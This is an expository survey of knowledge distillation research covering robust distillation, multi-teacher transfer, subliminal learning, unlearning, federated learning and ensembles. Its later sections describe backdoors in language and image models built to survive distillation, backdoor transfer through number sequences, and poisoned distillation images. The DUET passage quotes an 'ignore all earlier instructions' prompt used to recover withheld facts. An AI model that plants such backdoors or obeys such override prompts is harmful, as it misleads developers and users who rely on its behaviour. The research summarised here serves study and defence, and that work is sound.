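### Choosing who learns from whom

With more networks, there are more ways for errors to spread. In *Knowledge Transfer Graph for Deep Collaborative Learning*, Minami, Hirakawa and colleagues (2019) set each link between two networks separately. A link can be fully open, closed, or gradually strengthened during training. It can also transmit a network's predictions only on examples that network classifies correctly, so that its mistakes aren't passed on. An automated search tried up to 1,500 combinations of networks and link settings to find the one that most improved a chosen small network.

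The table shows that small network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Networks | CIFAR-100, all links open | CIFAR-100, chosen links | Tiny-ImageNet, all links open | Tiny-ImageNet, chosen links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.71% | 70.71% | 53.18% | 53.18% |
| 2 | 72.47% | 72.88% | 54.93% | 54.69% |
| 4 | 73.40% | 74.34% | 53.92% | 55.80% |
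| 6 | 73.85% | 74.22% | 49.37% | 55.16% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the small network was almost four points less accurate in a group of six networks with every link open than when it trained alone. With seven networks, its accuracy was 53.10%, so the harm doesn't simply grow with the size of the group. Choosing which links to open prevented this harm. The search for those links may have favoured ones that happened to suit the evaluation images, but links chosen on CIFAR-10 also worked on CIFAR-100, where a group of five reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 73.4% when all links were open.

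The group of four included two larger networks whose design scores 74.60% when trained alone. The small network nearly matched that score with about a third of the computation per prediction.

### Several teachers for one language model

For a language model, the distillation loss applies at every position in a text. With several teachers, the student can learn to match the average of their next-token probabilities. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a single language model kept most of an ensemble's advantage.

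Direct averaging requires all the teachers to divide text into the same tokens. If one model treats "unhelpful" as a single token and another splits it into "un" and "helpful", their probabilities are for different tokens. Developers may also have access to a teacher's text but not its probabilities. In either case, they can train the student on the teachers' answers. If each teacher generates the same number of answers to each question, the combined answers follow the average of the teachers' distributions. But the student needs many samples to learn how likely the rarer answers are.

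If one teacher answers a question correctly 90% of the time and another 50%, a student trained on equal numbers of their answers sees the correct one 70% of the time. In mathematics or programming, where a program can often check the result, the developer can discard the wrong answers, much as Minami and colleagues' selective links do. Open-ended questions may have no such check, and without one the student learns the teachers' shared mistakes along with their knowledge. It may also acquire traits that aren't visible in the teachers' answers.

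Averaging makes less sense when the teachers have different skills. *Teacher-Student Architecture for Knowledge Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an image model trained by four specialist teachers, one each for classifying pictures, detecting objects, outlining regions and estimating depth. Each teacher labelled a large set of images for its own task, and the model learned all four tasks from these labels. A language model could similarly learn programming from one teacher and translation from another, if someone knows which teacher to trust on each task.

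## Can robustness to attack be taught?

A student that can learn a teacher's accuracy might also learn to resist adversarial examples. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the first method, defensive distillation, which seemed to work extremely well. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, and the aim is security instead of a smaller network. The teacher trains at a high temperature, such as 100, and labels the training images with its softened probabilities. The student trains on these at the same temperature, then runs at temperature 1. The success rate of one attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also stopped a second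 attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in one small step.

### Why the first defence failed

The protection came from gradient masking. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the student learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At temperature 1, the logits are no longer divided by 100. With logits of 800 for cat and 400 for dog, the probability of dog is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both this probability and its gradient to zero.

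Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the original attack. The modified attack made the network classify 96.4% of images as the wrong digit they had chosen, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded on every image tested, for both digits and CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature had made the original attack fail more often, but it had almost no effect on how much a stronger attack needed to change an image (correlation −0.05). Transfer also defeated the defence, without using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner altered images until an ordinary network was very confident in a wrong answer,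 and the most extreme of these images always fooled the distilled network too. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they rescaled the logits.

The teacher in defensive distillation was trained only in the ordinary way, so it had no robustness to pass on. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that an ordinarily trained teacher with 0.0% robust accuracy produces students with 0.0% robust accuracy.

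### Learning from a robust teacher

Goldblum and colleagues then used adversarially trained teachers. Their students did not always become robust, since two networks can agree on a photograph and still disagree on a slightly altered copy of it. In one test, a small student that saw only unaltered photographs reached 38.2% robust accuracy under projected gradient descent, not far below its teacher's 44.5%. But a larger teacher with 45.8% produced a student with only 5.5%. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) found an even larger loss under AutoAttack. Their teacher had 42.5% robust accuracy and its student 0.5%, although the two had the same architecture and the student was slightly more accurate on unaltered images.

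Adversarially robust distillation (ARD), Goldblum and colleagues' solution, therefore attacks the student during training. For each image x with label y, the program looks for the permitted change δ that most increases the student's loss. It then trains the student to make the same prediction on the altered image as the teacher makes on the original. With p for the teacher's prediction, q for the student's, and a temperature of 1, the method is

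$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} H\big(y, q(x+\delta)\big)$$

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,D\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda\,H\big(y, q(x)\big)$$

Goldblum and colleagues usually set λ to zero, which removes the label from the second line. With the 44.5% teacher, the small student reached 50.2%, more than the teacher.

Without its label term, ARD is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. Melis and colleagues show that with an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, no matter how large the gap gets. If the teacher instead gives cat a probability of 0.7 and dog 0.2, the student's loss is lowest when its cat logit exceeds its dog logit by log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25.

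Later methods change the attack, the target or both. RSLAD, from Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removes the labels entirely. Its attack looks for the change that moves the student furthest from the teacher's prediction on the original image, and the student learns to match that prediction on both versions:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,D\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big) + \alpha\,D\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big)$$

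IAD keeps ARD's attack but relies less on a teacher that the altered image also misleads. The teacher's weight w is the probability it gives the correct class on that image, raised to a chosen power:

$$L = w\,D\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big) + (1-w)\,D\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big)$$

When w is small, the student mostly learns to keep its own prediction on the original image. AdaAD instead searches for the altered image on which the teacher's and student's predictions differ most, so the attack depends on both networks.

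In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe CGARD, which makes two altered copies of each image. The first is an attack on the student. The second is favourable to the teacher, which gives the correct class at least as much probability on this copy as on the original. CGARD adjusts both copies together to maximise the gap between the student's prediction on the first and the teacher's prediction on the second. The student then learns to make its prediction on the first copy match the teacher's predictions on both.

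Li and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with one teacher, which had 84.75% accuracy on unaltered images and 54.33% under AutoAttack. The second row shows students trained without a teacher, using the recipe that produced the teacher.

| Method | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, unaltered | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.50% | 48.04% | 79.99% | 45.11% |
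| Teacher's recipe, no teacher | 83.43% | 50.01% | 80.05% | 47.12% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% | 81.80% | 48.67% |
| IAD | 82.84% | 50.10% | 81.44% | 48.06% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 83.86% | 49.95% |
| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% | 82.19% | 50.86% |

ResNet-18 did as well with the teacher's training recipe as with ARD, so part of the usual gain over plain adversarial training comes from the better recipe. The best distillation method added about 2.5 percentage points for ResNet-18 and 3.7 for the smaller MobileNetV2. CGARD led the next best method by only 0.44 and 0.58 points, and by 0.49 and 0.72 on CIFAR-100.

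*CARD* (2026) also uses the student to improve the teacher. After a first round of distillation, it finds altered images on which the two disagree and uses the student's predictions on those images to refine the teacher. It then resumes training the student with the refined teacher.

### When a better teacher gives a worse student

The choice of teacher can matter far more than the choice of method. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students from publicly available robust models. The numbers in each teacher's name give its depth and width.

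| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's drop from its peak | Attacks that transfer to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |

The drop from the peak measures robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while still rising on training images. The smallest teacher produced the worst student here, although Zi and colleagues had suggested that students stop benefiting when the teacher is too much larger than they are.

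The last column gives the share of attacks on the student that also worked against the teacher. These attacks mostly failed against the two harmful teachers, which stayed highly confident. The two helpful teachers could still classify the attacked images correctly, but with less confidence. To test whether confidence was the problem, Lee and Chung mixed more and more of the correct label into the predictions of one helpful teacher. The student's predictions under attack then depended increasingly on which training data it had received. Giving more weight to training images whose attacks transfer made students more robust.

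### Images that a small student cannot learn

In a second study, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung traced the problem to particular training images. For each of four architectures, they took 60 CIFAR-10 models, ten from each of six training methods: adversarial training, a variant called TRADES, and distillation from four different teachers. They called an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 models, each taken at its peak robust accuracy, got it wrong. The share of such images is a joint failure rate on the training set.

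MobileNetV2, the smallest network, had 8,979 such images out of 50,000, and ResNet-18 had 5,217. Two much larger networks had only 1,697 and 1,559. Most of the images that a small network fails to learn are not mislabelled or meaningless, because larger networks can learn them.

Lee and Chung explain the harm with a model in which each image has one of two features. An image has several patches, one containing a signal and the rest random noise. The label y is +1 or −1. In most images the signal is a·y·u, where a is its strength and u is a feature that the student can learn. In a few it is a·y·v, where v is a second feature at right angles to u. The student is a two-layer network whose weights must stay at right angles to v, so v never affects its output.

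Both teachers are robust and confident on images with u. The "good" teacher can't use v either, so it gives each class a probability of one half on images with v. The "bad" teacher uses v and is confident on those images too, which makes it the better classifier.

Let z be the student's output in favour of the correct class on an attacked image, and t the teacher's output on the original. With σ(z) = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ), which turns an output into a probability, the gradient of the student's loss is

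$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - \sigma(t)$$

After the student has learned u, its loss on most images is low, so they barely change its weights. On an image with v, its output is still close to zero and σ(z) is about one half. With the good teacher, σ(t) is also one half, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. With the bad teacher, σ(t) is close to 1 and the gradient stays near −1/2. This pushes the student to become more confident, but it can't detect the signal, so it memorises the noise in that image. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to a new image and drown out the signal from u.

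Lee and Chung prove that the student learns u with either teacher. With the good teacher, the student's error under attack on new images with u approaches zero. With the bad teacher, that error is at least about one half, as bad as guessing, even though the student can handle these images. Ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way because labels always assign full confidence to one class, but it succeeds when there are no unlearnable images.

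The proof exaggerates the mismatch that would occur in practice. Its student cannot detect v at all, its good teacher is completely uncertain there, and the number of image dimensions must be at least roughly the square of the number of training examples. Lee and Chung therefore also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As they replaced more images, robust accuracy on test images fell both under adversarial training and with a confident teacher. With an uncertain teacher, it stayed stable, and the student never fitted all of its training images.

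They then compared two teachers across five distillation methods, including IGDM, which also transfers information about the teacher's gradients. On the unlearnable images, one teacher had an average entropy of 0.059 and the other had 1.882, where the maximum for ten classes is 2.303.

| Method | Low-entropy teacher, AutoAttack | Drop from peak | High-entropy teacher, AutoAttack | Drop from peak |
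|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 8.04 | 49.62% | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 7.62 | 48.66% | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 7.42 | 49.86% | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 8.03 | 52.08% | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 5.06 | 52.73% | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68% | 7.23 | 50.59% | 0.53 |

The drops are in percentage points under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack. Changing the teacher raised average robust accuracy by about ten points, while changing the method with the same teacher made a difference of at most 5.5. The students' accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, averaging 84.3% with one teacher and 85.1% with the other, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference in robustness.

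These two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison alone can't show that entropy is the cause. The earlier label-mixing experiment is better evidence because it changed only the teacher's confidence. Across a wider set of public models, the teacher's entropy on unlearnable images predicted the student's robustness well, while the teacher's own robust accuracy was negatively correlated with the student's robustness. Finding suitable images for this test takes only one adversarially trained model, not 60. High entropy on all images would not help, since the student still needs a confident teacher on the images it can learn.

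The two-feature model also helps explain why transferable attacks matter. If the teacher relies on a feature that the student can't represent, an attack designed against the student leaves that feature unchanged. The attack then fails to transfer, and the teacher remains confident on the attacked inputs, where its confidence is harmful.

### Two teachers

A robust teacher is usually less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network, so some methods use an ordinary teacher for unaltered images and a robust teacher for attacked ones. B-MTARD does this and adjusts the weights and temperatures during training so that neither teacher dominates. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) extends IBD, a method in which the student also imitates a robust teacher's internal activations,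 by adding an ordinary teacher in a similar role.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD, one teacher | 83.40% | 51.49% |
| IBD, one teacher | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| Takahashi and colleagues, two teachers | 84.02% | 51.89% |
| B-MTARD, two teachers | 89.52% | 45.12% |

Compared with the single-teacher methods, B-MTARD gains about six points of accuracy on unaltered images and loses about as many under attack. Takahashi and colleagues improved both figures only slightly, and training took about 1.5 times as long. When they added B-MTARD's automatic balancing to their own method, accuracy rose to 86.77% on unaltered images and fell to 47.14% under AutoAttack. A second teacher thus mostly lets the designer choose a different balance between the two kinds of accuracy. The student also needs enough capacity to benefit. With one million weights, the two-teacher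 student scored 43.55% under AutoAttack, below IBD's 44.29%.

### Two peers

Robust networks can also learn from each other without an already trained teacher. In *CAT*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023) noticed that networks trained by different adversarial methods resist attacks on different images. TRADES and adversarial logit pairing both encourage a network to give similar outputs on altered and unaltered versions of an image, yet networks trained by the two methods gave different answers on 21% of images.

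CAT trains two such networks side by side. It attacks each network separately, shows the resulting image to the other, and trains the attacked network to match its peer's prediction. This can help because attacks transfer only partly, so the peer is often less affected. Each network's training gives 95% of the weight to matching the peer's prediction and 5% to the network's own adversarial training loss. Training collapses without that 5%, which contains the correct labels.

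Trained alone on CIFAR-10, the two networks reached 49.21% and 48.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. Trained together, they reached 51.02% and 50.85%, and networks trained in a group of three reached between 51.28% and 51.74%. Two networks trained by the same method gained less. Liu and colleagues conclude that networks help each other more when their training methods differ more, but they compared only three pairs, and the top two pairs swap ranks when the attack is AutoAttack instead of projected gradient descent.

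They also trained a small network alongside a large one. The small network reached 51.72%, compared with 51.49% for RSLAD using an already trained teacher of the same large design, and each pass through the data took slightly less time. PeerAiD, which trains a specialised peer to teach the student, reached 50.25% in Li and colleagues' comparison, below RSLAD and AdaAD.

### Teaching a network whose robustness can be proved

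All the robust accuracies so far were measured using attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certificate rules this out for a given image, but certificates are hard to obtain for adversarially trained networks. Melis and colleagues tried to verify their teachers' predictions on ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and could not verify any.

Their method, AD-CERT, trains a student of the same architecture that is easier to verify. It combines ARD's teacher term with a second loss based on interval bounds. The program starts with the range of values that each pixel could take after a permitted change, then calculates the range that each layer could output. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer. The interval loss, L_IBP, trains the network towards this condition:

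$$L = (1-\alpha)\,D\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for two limits on the size of the change.

| | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

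At the larger limit, the student loses almost 20 points of accuracy on unaltered images. MTL-IBP, a similar method without a teacher, certified 64.41% and 35.41% of images at the smaller and larger limits, so most of the certified accuracy comes from the interval loss, and the teacher's predictions add less than one point. The kind of knowledge transferred matters more. With the same teacher at the smaller limit, a rival method that copies the teacher's internal features certified 59.80% of images, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. At the larger limit, SortNet, a specialised architecture trained without a teacher, certified more than both, at 40.39%.

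## What is lost or wrongly passed on when networks learn from each other?

A student can match its teachers on most inputs but do much worse than them on a small group. For example, when classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds, a network that relies on the background often misclassifies a waterbird on land. Developers can correct much of this by retraining the network's last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background is equally common.

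Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, corrected teachers in this way and distilled ten of them into a smaller student using only their outputs, without labels. They repeated the test on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women. The task is to recognise blond hair. The table gives accuracy on the group classified least accurately, such as blond men.

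| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected teachers, average | 90.9% | 90.1% |
| Small network trained on labels, then corrected | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Student of the averaged teachers | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Student with adaptive weighting | 87.9% | 91.9% |

The student of the averaged teachers did worse than a network of the same size that received the correction directly, without distillation. Overall accuracy can rise even as accuracy on the worst-served group falls, as happened on a third dataset, of online comments. The student was 90.8% accurate overall, compared with 85.9% for its teachers, but 75.0% accurate on the worst-served group, compared with 77.9% for its teachers.

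Distillation minimises the average loss, and in most Waterbirds training images the background matches the type of bird. A student can match its teachers on those images by learning the background, which is easier to recognise than the bird. The remaining images are too few to affect the average loss much. Averaging the teachers makes this worse, because it trains the student towards the majority even when a minority of teachers would do more to help the group with the lowest accuracy. The student's size also matters. When Kenfack and colleagues used a student as large as the teachers, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.2%.

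Their adaptive weighting uses one uncorrected network as an example of what to avoid. For each image, the program computes the gradient g_t that would move the student towards teacher t, and the gradient g_b that would move it towards the uncorrected network. The teacher's weight is

$$w_t = 1 - \cos(g_t, g_b)$$

A teacher whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the uncorrected network's gradient gets a weight of 0.1, while a teacher with a similarity of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8. In groups of five teachers, one corrected teacher was enough for a clear improvement. With no corrected teachers, the student reached only 55.0% on Waterbirds, about the same as a small uncorrected network trained on labels (54.1%).

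### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on more than the developer intended. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A system prompt, or standing instruction, tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything else. The researchers fine-tune the student, a copy of the original model without the system prompt, on the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

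In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the trait was a love of wolves. When the test used the same general system prompt as the fine-tuning, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. Without that prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation considers a teacher and a student that both start from weights θ₀. Let g be the gradient of the loss that gives the teacher its trait. The teacher takes one small step of size ε, to θ₀ − εg. Now choose any input, related to the trait or not, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on that input with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs have changed by about −εJg. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce half the squared difference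 from those outputs, its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\varepsilon\, J^{\top}J g$$

and its loss on the trait changes by

$$g \cdot \Delta\theta \approx -\eta\varepsilon\, \|Jg\|^2$$

The change in loss is never positive, so imitating the teacher on any input either moves the student towards the trait or has no effect on it. The argument depends on both networks having the same g and J. If they start from different weights, the change in loss could be positive or negative.

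Real training takes many steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at θ₀. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the argument still holds. They gave a network that classifies handwritten digits three spare outputs besides its ten class outputs, and trained the teacher on the class outputs only. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%.

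The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the spare outputs equally well. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the same kind of set-up and predicts weaker transfer when there are few spare outputs relative to the width of the layer that feeds them.

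In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific mechanism for language models. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it generated numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. The preference also did not transfer for animals such as rabbits and giraffes, for which adding the shift directly had no effect on the model's answers.

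A single shift doesn't explain everything that can transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, whereas the best single shift they could find reached 48.8%. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

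### How firm are the limits?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, and concluded that transfer requires an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight.

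In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions to both limits. A preference transferred in a 160-million-parameter model under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. They also tested whether teacher and student need a shared starting point. Their controls were students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows the share of students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

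| Difference between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Model size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance in every condition, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Between different models, the median transfer is small even though it excludes unsuccessful runs, and the strongest transfer often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

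Transfer between different models was more common when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, and a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the probability of the word "bear" itself, even when the text never mentions an animal. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in a related test that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary distillation through word probabilities that a text filter doesn't check.

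### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Distillation should remove many backdoors, because the student copies what the teacher does on the distillation data, which rarely contain the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors in language models did not reliably transfer to the student. An attacker who expects distillation can build a trigger that survives it by combining several common tokens. The full combination remains rare, but the individual tokens appear often enough for the student to learn the behaviour from the teacher's probabilities. *BackWeak* (2025) designs backdoors for image teachers that are meant to survive whatever distillation method the victim uses.

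Subliminal learning can also pass a backdoor from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, which it did 95.5% of the time. They then trained students from the same base model on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences. The sequences contained no names or French, so searching them for the trigger could not have revealed the backdoor. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on no other prompts. Training on the generated numbers alone also worked, but it took 50 times as many sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

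A student can learn a backdoor even from a clean teacher. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) describes an attack that poisons only the images used for distillation. The attacker alters images so that the clean teacher assigns them to a chosen class, and adds a trigger to each. The student then learns to associate the trigger with that class.

### Leaving a capability behind

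Developers sometimes want a student model to learn only some of its teacher's capabilities. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing an unwanted capability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, but a little fine-tuning usually brings it back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model's outputs alone don't reveal whether it has lost a capability. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's outputs on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the English model learned it. A new network with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the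 English model.

The method also works when no such clean model exists. Lee and colleagues applied standard unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a new network, which again relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model. In subliminal learning, by contrast, students pick up traits that their data don't show. The main difference is the starting weights. The students in most subliminal experiments start as copies of the teacher's base model, while Lee and colleagues' student starts from random weights. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that starting from random weights may not block every trait.

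Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly before distillation:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old network to erase. A larger α slows relearning but requires more distillation to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. In a test on weapons-related knowledge with a two-billion-parameter model, it slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. The researchers think the loss came from too little distillation.

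Distillation can also make a prompt's effect harder to undo. In *DUET* (2026), a prompt told a model to withhold facts about Harry Potter, and a student learned to imitate the prompted model. An instruction to ignore all earlier instructions raised the prompted model's score on those facts from 4.52 to 37.62, close to its score without the prompt. The student's score rose only from 5.98 to 7.27, because the student had no prompt to override.

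### A bad participant in joint training

Unlike the peers in mutual learning, the participants in federated learning, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared network without pooling their data. Each participant computes an update to the weights from its own data, and a server combines the updates. A participant may send a wrong update because of corrupted data, broken hardware or a deliberate attack. Researchers use the term "Byzantine" for participants that may send anything.

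Suppose five participants propose changing one weight by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −20. The mean is −3.14, so one bad participant has reversed the direction of the change. It could have produced any mean by choosing its number accordingly. The median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the last participant had sent −1,000,000.

In 2017, Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule for choosing one update when at most f of n participants are faulty. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the lowest total. Here n is 5 and f is 1, so each total includes two distances.

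| Update | Krum score |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 0.25 |
| −20 | 873.64 |

Krum therefore also chooses 1.0. In a real network, Krum compares whole updates, each containing millions of numbers, while the median usually treats each weight separately.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that a rule's breakdown point is the largest share of faulty participants it can withstand. The mean has a breakdown point of zero. The median works as long as fewer than half of the participants are faulty, and Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 participants when f of them are faulty. With 21 participants, the median tolerates ten faulty ones and Krum tolerates nine.

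An attacker can still shift the median slightly. Whether the bad participant sends −20 or 0.8, the median is 1.0, below the honest participants' median of 1.05, and small errors in the same direction can add up over many rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) therefore combines running averages of each participant's updates. Random variation in honest updates largely cancels out over time, which makes a persistent bias easier to detect.

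Faulty updates are harder to filter out when honest participants have different data. Suppose the updates are 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, and up to two participants may be faulty. If the two that sent 5 are faulty, the honest average is 1. If two of those that sent 1 are faulty, it is about 3.67. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so its estimate of the honest average will be off by at least 1.33 in one of them. If everyone is honest, using the median, which is 1, leaves out the two participants with unusual data, who might be hospitals with a different mix of patients.

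*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) turns this into a general limit. Let gᵢ be the gradient of honest participant i, and ḡ the average over the set H of honest participants. Suppose their differences satisfy

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|g_i - \bar g\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\bar g\|^2$$

No rule can then guarantee a useful result if the faulty share is 1/(2 + B²) or more. That limit is one half when B is 0 and one third when B is 1. Below that limit, some error proportional to G² is unavoidable, however long training continues.

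Better rules can reduce the error but can't remove this limit. *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (2019) groups participants with similar data so that a robust rule can compare them with each other, but an attacker can more easily outnumber a small group. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) uses a squared distance that stops growing beyond a set value, which caps the influence of any extreme update. Someone still has to choose the cap, and a low one also limits the influence of honest participants whose data are unusual. If the threat is poisoned data rather than a faulty participant, developers can instead train separate networks on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting.

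## Can an ensemble withstand an attacker who knows all its members?

To fool an ensemble, an attacker has to change an image so that enough members misclassify it. If three networks vote, fooling one is not enough. An ensemble could therefore be robust even if each member is easy to fool, provided that attacks rarely transfer between members. It could also avoid the loss of accuracy on unaltered images that adversarial training causes.

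Ordinary ensembles offer almost no protection against an attacker who knows all their members. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained groups of three, five and eight small networks on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, then attacked each group as a whole. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than a third of the standard 8/255, the groups classified 1.1%, 1.8% and 2.8% of the images correctly. When the limit was 0.02, accuracy was zero for all three.

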